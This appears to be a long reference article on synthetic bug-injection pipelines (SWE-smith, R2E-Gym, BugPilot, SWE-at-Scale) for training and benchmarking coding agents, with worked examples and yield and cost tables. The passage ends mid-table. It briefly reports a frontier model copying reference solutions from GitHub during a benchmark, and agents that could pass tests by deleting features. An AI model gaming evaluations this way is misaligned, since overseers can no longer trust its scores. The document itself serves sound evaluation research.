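# Synthetic bug injection for training and evaluating coding agents

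## What is an injected-bug task, and how does it differ from one taken from a real issue?

Synthetic bug injection produces tasks for training and testing coding agents, which are AI systems that read, run and edit software largely on their own. A pipeline (a chain of programs, often including a language model) breaks a working software project. An agent then tries to repair it, and the project's tests show whether the repair worked. An *injected bug* is a fault that a pipeline puts into working code, by a deliberate edit or as a side effect of another change. An *organic bug* is one that arose in ordinary software development. Researchers inject bugs mainly because they want tens of thousands of repair tasks, and collecting usable ones from the recorded history of software is slow.

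### The parts of a repair task

Tasks with injected bugs and tasks with organic bugs have the same parts. Each includes a repository, which is the full source code of a project, inside a container, which is a sealed-off copy of an operating system with everything the project needs to run. Each also includes a plain-language report of the problem, a set of tests (usually hidden from the agent) and a reference patch. A patch is a list of lines to delete and lines to add, and the reference patch is a working repair that the makers of the task keep for checking the tests.

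A small example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Somebody reported that Django queried its database during login even when it had no username to look up. The developers fixed this with two lines that make the function return before querying the database if the username or password is missing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the report and the fix.

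The tests fall into two groups. A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the faulty code and passes once the fault is repaired. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both before and after the repair, and guards against repairs that break something else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, and its median task has 51 further tests that check that older functions still work. An agent resolves a task only if its patch passes every required test in both groups. Its *resolve rate* is the share of tasks it resolves, with one attempt per task unless stated otherwise.

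All of this depends on the tests being fair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Many tasks from real projects don't meet this standard.

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools such as a shell and a file editor, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) includes results from earlier work in which GPT-4o resolves 38.8% of one benchmark in one scaffold and 23.0% in another. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's thoughts, actions and tool outputs on one task.

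Researchers also use trajectories to train agents. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a strong teacher model attempts a set of tasks, the researchers discard every trajectory that did not solve its task, and a weaker student model trains to reproduce the rest. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. The trajectories averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

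In *reinforcement learning* with a pass/fail reward, the student makes the attempts itself, without a teacher. The reward is, say, 1 if its patch passes all the required tests and 0 if it does not, and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. The student can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Both methods depend on tests that run. Jimenez and colleagues also released about 19,000 issues with their fixes for training, but without containers to run the code in. A student model can learn to copy the developers' final patches from such data but cannot test its own repairs, so the supply of complete tasks became a bottleneck.

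### Benchmarks built from real issues

The usual benchmarks for coding agents come from GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects. Users and developers file *issues* there to report bugs or request features. Developers respond with *pull requests*, proposed changes that a project's maintainers may merge into the code. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue report is 195 words long, and the average reference patch changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

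Real issues include feature requests, so a score on them measures more than bug repair. An injected bug always breaks something that used to work.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks with clear reports and fair tests. OpenAI selected them in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. By February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

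Those last figures probably reflect more than skill. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its older models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests import a function under a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. A model that scores 95.5% misses only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks, so even if every miss were a flawed task, it would still have passed about 60 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible. Memory is probably part of the explanation, since OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the report, for some tasks.

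OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* from pairs of consecutive commits (saved changes to a project). Each task takes its starting code from the older commit and its reference patch and tests from the newer one. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The average patch is 107 lines across four files, much larger than in SWE-bench. Early scores were well below the maximum.

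That headroom shrank within eight months as the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the same audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues released a revised public set after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. They also cut agents off from the internet, because one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those 351. On the 642 tasks that remain in the set, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Scores vary more on a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%, with Opus 5 again the highest.

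The standard tests on real issues have little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models. Smaller open models, like those Yang and colleagues train on injected bugs, score far lower, so even SWE-bench Verified can still show when they improve.

### Three training sets that are easy to confuse

An agent should not train on the tasks later used to evaluate it, so researchers have built separate collections for training. Three of the best known differ in ways that are easy to miss when they are all called "synthetic".

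SWE-Gym uses only real issues. Pan and colleagues applied the SWE-bench recipe to other Python projects and extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 of them. The candidates had no working containers, and old versions of a project often need old versions of other software, which somebody has to find and install. The researchers therefore concentrated on 11 projects. This still took about 200 hours of human labour and produced 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from the data-analysis library pandas. Developers wrote the faulty code, the repairs and the tests, and the reports are the original issues.

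*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks from commits rather than issues, which gives it far more material because most commits have no issue attached. The researchers used rules and a language model to search the histories of Python projects for commits with substantial code changes. The code just before the commit serves as the faulty version, and the agent has to redo the developer's work. If the commit came with suitable tests, the researchers used those, and otherwise they generated tests automatically.

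A model then writes the report. Jain and colleagues found that a model given only the code change tends to write a generic one, so they also supply the fail-to-pass tests. The full collection has 8,135 tasks, and their experiments use the 4,578 from projects outside SWE-bench.

SWE-smith (Yang and colleagues) creates tasks by adding bugs to the current version of a project, for instance by having a model rewrite a function badly. A change becomes a task only if it makes at least one existing test fail. A model then writes the bug report. This method produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

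To reverse the Django example, a pipeline of this kind would start with today's Django, which contains the two-line check, and delete the check. If a test in Django's own suite then failed, the deletion would become a task, and a model would describe the symptoms. The agent could see nearly the same faulty function as in the organic task, and nearly the same patch would fix it. The example is hypothetical because Yang and colleagues exclude Django and every other SWE-bench project.

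Yang and colleagues label SWE-Gym "Real", R2E-Gym "Synth" and SWE-smith "Both" in a table comparing the datasets. SWE-smith is presumably "Both" because some of its bugs re-create the state of the code before a real pull request. Every fault in R2E-Gym comes from code that developers actually had in their project, yet the labels make it look further from real software than SWE-smith. It is more useful to ask whether each part of a task is real or synthetic.

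| Kind of task | Who wrote the faulty code? | Who wrote the report? | Who wrote the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Verified, SWE-Gym | Developers | The users or developers who filed the issue | Developers, along with the repair |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Developers | The benchmark's makers, from issues, pull requests and commit messages | Developers, along with the repair; reviewers removed unsuitable ones |
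| R2E-Gym | Developers | A model, with the tests to hand | Developers where the commit had tests; otherwise a test generator |
| SWE-smith, reverted pull requests | A model, imitating older code by developers | A model, with a failing test to hand | Developers, before the pipeline broke the code |
| SWE-smith, other bugs | A model or a mutation rule (a fixed recipe for altering code) | A model, with a failing test to hand | Developers, before the pipeline broke the code |

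Only the last two rows contain injected bugs. The first three are *mined tasks*, built from a repository's real history. A task can be synthetic in one column and real in the next, so "synthetic" is a matter of degree. A good result from training on R2E-Gym is evidence about generated reports and tests, but provides very little evidence about injected bugs, because R2E-Gym has none.

Benchmarks built from real issues aren't entirely natural either. For SWE-Bench Pro, people rewrote the issue reports, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests expect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be less well specified. An agent that does well on SWE-Bench Pro can carry out a detailed specification, but it may not be able to make sense of a user's three-line complaint.

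The column for tests doesn't show when the tests were written, which probably matters more than it seems to. In SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests were added with the fix. The real bug had typically passed the project's existing tests, which is partly why it survived long enough for someone to report it. In SWE-smith, the tests came first, and the pipeline discards any change they don't catch, so its bugs are in code that developers had already thought to test. Such bugs might be easier to find, though that depends on how much the report reveals and whether the agent can run those tests.

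The correct code for an injected bug existed before the bug did, and if the project is public, that code may well be in the model's training data. Injection avoids the problem of memorised issues and patches, since nobody has published that particular fault, but the model may still remember the original working function.

The rest of this reference is about whether results on injected bugs hold for organic ones, both in training (does an agent that practises on injected bugs get better at real issues?) and in evaluation (does an agent's score on injected bugs predict its score on real issues?). The answers could differ. Practice on quite unrealistic faults might still teach an agent generally useful habits, such as finding its way around a large codebase, running tests and checking its own work. Unrealistic bugs are a bigger problem in evaluation, because if they are easy in ways that organic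 ones are not, and some agents benefit from this more than others, the scores will rank the agents in the wrong order.

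## How does SWE-smith break a working repository?

For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues got the current version of a project running once and then broke it hundreds of times. Jimenez and colleagues had built SWE-bench by starting from fixes that developers had already written, and then had to get each old version of the software running.

### One environment per repository

SWE-smith started with the 5,000 most downloaded packages in the Python Package Index, the standard catalogue of Python software. It excluded the 12 SWE-bench projects and any package with fewer than 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to install each remaining project and run its tests, which took 17 steps and cost 72 cents on average. A researcher spent 3 to 20 minutes per project reading the record of the agent's steps, picking out the commands that worked and checking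 that more than 80% of the project's tests passed. The researcher gave up on 17 projects and ended with 128.

SWE-smith took about 20 hours of human labour, a tenth of what SWE-Gym took. All the bugs in a project share one container image (a saved copy of the container), so the images take up only 295 GB, compared with 6 TB for SWE-Gym.

### From working code to a repair task

An invented example shows the remaining steps. Suppose that a project includes this function, which works out how many pages a website needs for a list of items:

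```python
def page_count(n_items, per_page):
    """Return the number of pages needed to show n_items."""
    if per_page < 1:
        raise ValueError("per_page must be at least 1")
    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down. Adding `per_page - 1` first makes the result round up instead, so 21 items at 10 per page need 3 pages. The developers have written three tests:

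```python
def test_full_pages():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2

def test_partly_full_page():
    assert page_count(21, 10) == 3

def test_zero_per_page():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        page_count(5, 0)
```

The pipeline now produces a *candidate*, an edit that may or may not break something. In this case, a model deletes the `- 1`:

```diff
-    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
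+    return (n_items + per_page) // per_page
```

The pipeline applies the edit and runs the project's tests. With 20 items at 10 per page, the function now returns 3 instead of 2, so `test_full_pages` fails while the other two tests still pass. That is enough to turn the candidate into a task with one fail-to-pass test and two pass-to-pass tests. A model then writes the bug report. Nobody has to write a reference patch, because the same edit in reverse repairs the fault:

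```diff
-    return (n_items + per_page) // per_page
+    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

An agent doesn't have to restore this exact line. Any other correct way of rounding up also passes the tests.

The pipeline discards a candidate if every test that used to pass still passes. For example, changing `per_page < 1` to `per_page <= 0` would not produce a task, because the two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers. The pipeline can also discard real bugs this way. If the developers had never written `test_full_pages`, no test would have failed because of the missing `- 1`, and the pipeline would have discarded that bug. It also discards candidates that make the tests run for more than two minutes.

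The *yield*, the share of candidates that become tasks, therefore depends on a project's tests as well as on the edits. In 27 of the 128 projects, at least three quarters of the candidates became tasks, and in 10 projects fewer than a quarter did. Yang and colleagues found that yields were generally lower where the tests covered less of the code.

The fail-to-pass tests stay in the repository while the agent works. An agent could run the tests in the example, see that `page_count(20, 10)` returns 3 and find the faulty function without reading the report. For this and other reasons, Yang and colleagues consider SWE-smith tasks unsuitable for evaluation as they stand. They suggest deleting the fail-to-pass tests and checking the reports for vague descriptions and leaked solutions. The visible tests might matter in training too, because an agent could learn to look for a failing test, which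 a real issue often doesn't have yet.

### Bugs written by a model

SWE-smith produces candidate bugs in five ways, two of which use a language model, usually OpenAI's o3-mini, to write new code. In *LM Modify*, the model receives a working function or class and must return a version with a logical bug that will break existing tests. Each prompt includes three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or catching an error without reporting it. The bug must be hard to detect, so the prompt rules out syntax errors. Yang and colleagues also had to forbid comments about the bug, because the models otherwise tended to mark its location with one.

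In *LM Rewrite*, the researchers delete the body of a function but keep its signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring (the description in quotation marks underneath). The model gets the rest of the file and has to write the missing code, from a prompt that doesn't mention bugs.

For `page_count`, the model might write this:

```python
def page_count(n_items, per_page):
    """Return the number of pages needed to show n_items."""
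    return -(-n_items // per_page)
```

The two minus signs are a common Python trick for rounding up, and the function gives the right number of pages for both 20 and 21 items. But the docstring doesn't mention the check on `per_page`, and the model left it out. A call with zero items per page now raises a `ZeroDivisionError` instead of the `ValueError` that the third test expects. Because that test fails, SWE-smith can use the rewrite as a task.

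In LM Modify, the model deliberately breaks the correct code it is given, so the bugs reflect the nine suggestions and what the model has learned about bugs. In LM Rewrite, the model tries to write correct code and any bug is an accident, as most developers' bugs are. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a later paper on bug synthesis, describes the faults from such rewriting as discrepancies that can arise naturally during development.

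Some of these accidental bugs, however, are as much gaps in the documentation as errors in the code. In the example, the model did everything the docstring asked for. LM Rewrite bugs also involve larger changes. The median LM Rewrite task changes 24 lines, compared with 3 for LM Modify, probably because a model that writes a function from scratch changes many lines unrelated to the bug.

Another drawback of relying on accidental bugs is that a better model should make fewer of them. With o3-mini, about 65% of the rewrites already failed to produce a task. Models have improved a great deal since then, so LM Rewrite would probably yield fewer bugs today and cost more per bug, at least with the strongest models. LM Modify shouldn't have this problem, since a model that is better at programming is presumably also better at introducing bugs on purpose.

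In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a whole dataset by re-implementation. They removed the body of a function, or of every method in a class, and had the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B write it again. They generated 21,804 variants from 35 versions of seven projects and kept the 9,459 (43%) that compiled and failed at least one test.

One example in SWE-smith comes from pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The original code converts data to and from Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In one variant, the model leaves out the code that handles invalid input. In another, it calls `b64encode` instead of `encodebytes`. These standard library functions do nearly the same thing, but `encodebytes` inserts line breaks, and that difference makes a test fail. A developer could plausibly make either mistake.

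Pham and colleagues also changed how the pipeline chooses what to rewrite. As well as picking components at random, they tried making the probability proportional to the number of tests that run a component:

P(c) = (number of tests that run c) / (sum of that number over all components)

With this rule, a function run by 30 tests is ten times as likely to be chosen as one run by 3. The rule is meant to put bugs in central parts of the program and avoid trivial ones, but it also concentrates the bugs even more in well-tested code.

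Pham and colleagues also found that reversing a rewrite can be an unnatural way to repair it. If the new function looks nothing like the original, the reverse edit replaces the whole function to fix what may be a single mistake. For training, they instead had an agent repair each variant and kept the patches that passed the tests.

### Rules, old pull requests and combinations

*Procedural modification* needs no language model. A parser turns the code into a *syntax tree*, a diagram in which each statement or expression branches into its parts. A program changes the tree and converts it back into text. For instance, the tree for `n_items + per_page - 1` has a subtraction at the top, with the sum on one side and the 1 on the other. If the program keeps only the sum, it produces the same bug that the model made above.

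SWE-smith has 13 such rules. Some change an expression by swapping its operands, replacing an operator, shortening a chain of operations or adding or subtracting 1 from a constant. Others delete a loop, a condition, an assignment or error-handling code. Two rearrange code by swapping the branches of an if/else statement or shuffling the lines of a function. The last three change classes by removing methods, shuffling them or removing inheritance from a parent class.

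Yang and colleagues score each function by counting its conditions, loops, comparisons and similar features. Most of the rules skip functions with low scores, because they contain little of interest to break. Each rule also has a set probability of acting at each suitable place, so that it doesn't delete every condition in a long function at once.

Some rules produce tasks far more often than others. Swapping if/else branches produced a task 49% of the time, while shuffling the methods of a class did so only 2% of the time (47 of 2,504 attempts). The order of methods in a Python class rarely matters, so nearly all of those shuffles did not change how the program worked.

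*PR Mirror* undoes a past pull request in the current version of the code. Git can reverse an edit automatically, but this usually failed because later changes had moved the relevant lines. Yang and colleagues therefore gave a model the old edit and the current file, and had it rewrite the file without the edit. They skipped pull requests that change more than eight files because no agent had solved a SWE-bench task that edits more than six.

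To check the method, SWE-smith tried to re-create 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django and recovered 92. In 84 of these, exactly the same tests fail as in the original task. In the other 8, only some of them do, because the project has removed the rest. The 92% yield is much higher than the 33.8% for pull requests in general, probably because SWE-bench had already selected pull requests with a test for the change, which many others lack. Even a successful reversal puts old behaviour into newer code, so the bug may not show up exactly as it did originally.

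Finally, *Combine* merges bugs that have passed the test filter. Bugs from LM Modify, LM Rewrite and the rules mostly affect a single function or class, and the researchers wanted tasks that require repairs in several places. They typically merged two to four bugs from one file, or two to five from different files in the same folder. Among SWE-bench tasks that edit several files, 75% stay within one folder. The pipeline uses each bug in at most one combination of each kind and reruns the tests on the merged version.

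Combined tasks are larger because an agent must repair every fault that a required test detects. But the faults may be unrelated, so finding one may give no clue about the next. When a real fix touches three functions, there is usually one reason for all three edits, and an agent that understands the cause can work out where else to look.

### Yields and costs

The pipeline turned 100,074 candidates into 50,137 tasks:

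| Method | Candidates | Valid tasks | Yield | Cost per candidate | Tests broken (median) | Lines edited (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 4 | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 4 | 24 |
| Procedural | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| PR Mirror | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 3 | 14 |
| Combine | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | 15 | 11 |
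| All | 100,074 | 50,137 | 50.1% | 0.97¢ | 6 | 5 |

The costs cover only payments for using language models. The average in the bottom row is calculated from the other rows. Yang and colleagues give 2.32 cents instead, which doesn't fit their other figures, including their total of about $1,000 for all the bugs. The line counts are approximate, since an appendix to their paper gives higher medians for three of the methods, such as 20 lines for PR Mirror and 19 for Combine. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 has the same headline figures.

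A low yield raises the price of each usable bug. Getting 1,000 valid tasks from LM Modify takes about 1,786 candidates (1,000 / 0.560), which cost $6.79 at 0.38 cents each. LM Rewrite takes about 2,857 candidates (1,000 / 0.350), which cost $112.29 at 3.93 cents each, more than 16 times as much. Most of the difference comes from LM Rewrite's higher price per candidate, probably because the model has to read a whole file and write a function from scratch.

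LM Rewrite, the more expensive method, costs only about 11 cents per bug. Bug reports add 2.54 cents per task, which is more than LM Modify spends on creating the bug itself. In total, 1,000 tasks with reports cost about $32 with LM Modify and $138 with LM Rewrite. Yang and colleagues generated reports for only about 10,000 tasks and spent $1,360 on the whole dataset.

Costs this low give little financial reason to choose one kind of bug over another, and the number of bugs of each kind in the dataset doesn't reflect any judgement about quality. LM Modify contributes more than a third of the tasks and LM Rewrite about a twelfth, although Yang and colleagues found LM Modify bugs the least useful for training.

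SWE-smith also compares the two approaches on Flask, another SWE-bench project. The SWE-bench method produced 11 tasks from 2,434 pull requests and took an estimated 38 hours of labour, or nearly three and a half hours per task. LM Modify produced 267 tasks from 402 candidates. Setting up the project took 10 minutes, making the bugs took 23 minutes and cost $2.47, and running the tests took 14 minutes. The whole process took 47 minutes, or about 11 seconds per task.

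The injected bugs in Flask broke 422 of the project's 474 tests (89%) at least once, while the 11 organic tasks broke 15 of 207 (7%). Much of that gap may come from having 24 times as many injected tasks. Yang and colleagues point to another cause: developers write most tests alongside working code, and a well-run project doesn't accept changes that make those tests fail. Many tests therefore never correspond to a bug in the project's recorded history. Injection can use all of them, which gives an agent practice in parts of the code that organic tasks never reach. Some of the injected faults, though, are perhaps ones that developers would have caught before anyone else saw them.

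### Other languages

The original pipeline works only on Python because it relies on Python's own parser. In January 2026, the SWE-bench (2026) team, which maintains SWE-smith, extended the rule-based method to JavaScript with 14 rules. Of 35,697 candidates, 6,099 (17%) became tasks, compared with 40% for the Python rules.

Of the 74 JavaScript projects, 40 produced no tasks, though not necessarily because JavaScript code is harder to break. In half of those 40, the pipeline couldn't read the test results correctly, and the other half had too few candidates to be worth testing. The remaining 34 projects had a yield of about 31%. The best source was mathjs, a mathematics library with a lot of arithmetic and thorough tests, where 845 of 1,346 candidates became tasks.

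By March 2026, Yang and collaborators had also released about 8,200 tasks in Go, 7,500 in Java, 5,300 in Rust and 5,100 in C++, as well as a set in PHP. Python still has the most tasks, about 51,000.

### Earlier work on injected bugs

Researchers were breaking code to train repair models before coding agents existed. The closest precedent for SWE-smith's test filter is probably *SelfAPR* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used rules to alter older versions of 17 Java projects, for example by replacing an operator or removing a statement, then compiled and tested each result. This produced 1,039,873 broken programs, of which 408,858 failed a test and the rest didn't compile. After training on these, their model correctly repaired 110 of 818 organic bugs from the Defects4J collection. The researchers wanted the model to learn names and expressions that rarely occur outside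 a project, and they credit this for 20 of the 65 repairs in one part of the collection.

Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, doubted that random damage resembles human error. In their data, programmers forgot parentheses about ten times as often inside other parentheses as elsewhere, while random deletion removes them anywhere. They therefore trained a "breaker" model on real mistakes. First, a "fixer" model tried to repair broken Python code from GitHub, and a parser checked the results. The breaker was trained on the successful repairs in reverse, so that it would introduce similar errors into good code, and the fixer then trained on these errors too. After two rounds, the fixer's accuracy on real syntax errors rose from 62.0% to 90.5%. Without the breaker it still reached 88.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on real errors.

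In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained two models against each other in a system called BugLab. One model chose where to insert a small bug, such as a wrong variable or operator, and the other had to find and repair it. BugLab ran no tests, so some of the changes it made as bugs did not affect what the program did. The researchers concluded that its bugs were "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic".

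Their best repair model located and repaired 70.3% of the cases in a set with randomly injected bugs, but only 26.4% of 2,374 small organic bugs from Python packages. The injected bugs were still somewhat useful for comparing models. With the better of two network designs, four training methods ranked in the same order on both sets. But the results of training against the bug-planting model and training on random bugs differed by only 0.2 percentage points on the injected bugs, compared with 3 points on the organic ones.

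## How do later pipelines try to make injected bugs more natural?

SWE-smith made injected bugs cheap and plentiful. The main objection in later papers is that a model asked to break a function tends to make a small change in one place, and often makes a similar one if asked again. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) criticizes SWE-smith's bugs for belonging to a few types and having short repairs, typically in a single file. *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) adds that the fault is usually close to the failing test, whereas real faults often show up far from their cause.

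### Bugs as side effects of new features

Many real bugs appear when developers change working code to support something new. BugPilot imitates this in a method called *FeatAdd*. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 gets one of the 128 SWE-smith projects in its container, with instructions to explore the code, choose a suitable new feature and build it without breaking existing functionality. The feature must involve related changes in at least two files. If the finished work makes an existing test fail, the whole edit becomes a task, and a model writes the bug report as in SWE-smith.

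The `page_count` function from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose the agent decides that websites should be able to show every item on one page, and uses a page size of zero to mean this:

```python
def page_count(n_items, per_page):
    """Return the number of pages needed to show n_items."""
    if per_page == 0:  # show everything on one page
        return 1
    if per_page < 0:
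        raise ValueError("per_page must not be negative")
    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

`test_zero_per_page` still checks for a `ValueError` when the page size is zero, so the test fails. The new code does what the agent intended, but it changes behaviour that other parts of the program may rely on.

This may not be a bug at all, since a developer who wanted the feature would probably change the test instead. Some FeatAdd tasks have the same problem. In one, the agent apparently added a "technology" category to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it compares the available categories with a fixed list. According to the bug report, only the expected categories should appear, so the repair amounts to hiding or removing the new feature. In another task, a test in the code-highlighting library Pygments failed with the message "congrats, you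 improved a contrast!" because a colour scheme had become easier to read. Other examples look more like ordinary bugs, such as a memory leak in the type-checking library typeguard.

The average FeatAdd edit contains 207 lines of code, compared with 9 for SWE-smith, and 233 lines of documentation. It changes 2.2 existing files and creates 2.4 new ones. An agent that repairs a FeatAdd bug therefore has much more to search through. However, the project's original tests don't cover the new feature, so the agent could probably pass them by deleting the feature, even though a real maintainer would usually want to keep it.

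Sonwane and colleagues also had the same agent and model add bugs to the same projects on purpose, to test whether it matters that the bugs are accidental. For this baseline, *BugInstruct*, they prompted the agent to write a subtle bug that makes an existing test fail and that nobody could find just by reading the code. Suggested techniques included letting two operations share a list, or having a function alter an object it should only check. White (2025), in a summary also titled *BugPilot*, explains that this baseline separates the effect of the bugs being accidental from the effect of using an agent to make them.

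The prompts differ in more than intent, so comparing FeatAdd with BugInstruct doesn't fully isolate the effect of intent. FeatAdd requires changes in several files and leaves the choice of feature open, while BugInstruct steers the agent towards particular kinds of fault and produces edits averaging only 14.5 lines of code. If FeatAdd bugs turn out to be better for training, their size or variety could be the reason. SWE-smith also mixes deliberate and accidental bugs, since its LM Rewrite method relies on accidents, though only within a single function or class.

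It is also unclear how accidental FeatAdd bugs are. A caption in the BugPilot paper describes a pipeline that asks the model to keep changing the code until a test fails, while the main text and White's summary describe only a check at the end. If the caption is accurate, bugs that appear only after the model is told to continue are not accidental.

### Will better models still break things?

FeatAdd relies on agents accidentally introducing bugs when they add features. Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge that it may become less effective if strong models stop making such mistakes, and suggest using the weaker student model to create the bugs instead.

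Strong models still break working code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, with each request carried out on the code left by the previous one. In 23% to 43% of the chains, depending on the agent, the agent broke a test that had been passing. The rate was 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 28.1% for Opus 5 and 22.9% for Opus 5.5, so it is falling in at least one model family.

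These figures overstate the supply of bugs for FeatAdd. The broken tests usually covered the agent's own earlier work, but FeatAdd needs an agent to break tests that came with the project. Each chain also gave the agent 20 chances to break something. If every request were equally likely to cause a breakage, breakages in 43% of chains would mean about 3 per 100 requests, and 23% would mean about 1. At those rates, a pipeline that needs a full agent run for each request would produce few bugs for its cost.

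Agents may introduce more accidental bugs in harder projects. *TensorBench* (2026) tests agents on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, where 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke an existing test, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6. For OpenAI's Codex models, the rate rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5.

### Learning from reversed fixes

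*SWE-at-Scale* draws on real bugs made by developers. Each fix in a project's history records the code before and after the change, so reversing the fix shows correct code becoming faulty. Yasunaga and Liang had trained their breaker on reversed fixes for syntax errors, and *SWE-at-Scale* extends the idea to bugs that only tests can detect.

The researchers began with more than 134,000 fixes from four existing datasets, including SWE-Gym. They excluded projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified and removed edits that mostly changed comments, imports or formatting. They also checked that each patch could be applied in both directions, then sampled the remaining fixes to balance bug types and projects. This left 13,407 fixes from 688 projects.

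They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on the reversed fixes. The model receives a complete, correct file with numbered lines and has to produce the patch that brings the bug back. It isn't told where to edit, so it has to learn where developers make mistakes as well as how. After training, it can propose bugs for Python files from projects it has never seen, whereas SWE-smith's PR Mirror can only put an old bug back into the project it came from. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a bug injector on reversed pull requests, as part of a self-play system.

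A second variant, SWE-at-Scale+, uses separate models to describe a bug and to edit the code. A larger model first describes each reversed fix in words, including where the change goes, what the code does now, what to alter and what effect to expect. The 9B model learns to write similar descriptions for new files, and another model, the *executor*, then makes the change.

For `page_count`, the description might be "divide `n_items` by `per_page`, round down and leave the rest of the function alone." The executor receives this as an ordinary request to modify code, with no mention of a bug. The researchers wanted to limit the influence of the executor's biases about what bugs look like. A model told to plant a bug might also leave clues, such as the comments that Yang and colleagues had to forbid.

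Both variants work on one file at a time, so they do more to make bugs less repetitive than to make them less local. Their edits still average nearly 19 lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified.

### Yields and costs

SWE-at-Scale compared methods on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a method started with the repaired code and had up to five attempts to break it. It succeeded if at least one attempt made a passing test fail through a nontrivial change. Replacing a function's code with `return None`, for example, was considered trivial.

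SWE-at-Scale succeeded on 72.6% of the starting points and the best version of LM Rewrite on 72.2%, so learning from real fixes did not by itself produce usable bugs more often. Describing the bug in words first, as SWE-at-Scale+ does, raised the rate to 94.0%. These rates are not comparable with the SWE-smith yields in the previous section, which count single attempts.

FeatAdd had a much lower success rate, because nothing ensures that a new feature will break a test. The resolve rates the researchers report for FeatAdd tasks are all multiples of 1/29, so perhaps only 29 of the 500 starting points produced a usable task. However, they ran FeatAdd with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 might have broken more tests.

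FeatAdd also used far more tokens: 2.29 million per task, about 131 times as many as the 17,450 for the basic version of SWE-at-Scale. LM Modify used between 4,460 and 10,230, depending on the model, and LM Rewrite between 34,920 and 62,820. FeatAdd probably uses more because its agent explores a project, writes hundreds of lines and runs commands, while the 9B model reads one file and writes one patch. Training that model takes extra compute, but it required only a single GPU.

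The high cost therefore seems to come from using an agent to build whole features, and more natural bugs needn't be so expensive. If SWE-at-Scale's bugs are as realistic as its human reviewers thought, a pipeline can get much of the benefit of natural bugs at a lower cost than LM Rewrite.

### Do the bugs repeat?

A pipeline that can produce many different bugs from one file needs fewer projects, and setting up projects takes most of the human labour. The SWE-at-Scale researchers tested this by generating 200 candidates for each of 50 files. They sorted the usable ones into types and calculated the *entropy* of the types for each file:

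H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of the file's usable bugs that belong to type k. If all the bugs are of one type, the entropy is 0. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The researchers averaged the result over the 50 files and ran LM Modify for comparison:

| After 200 candidates per file | SWE-at-Scale | LM Modify |
|---|---|---|
| Usable candidates | about 47% | 44.1% |
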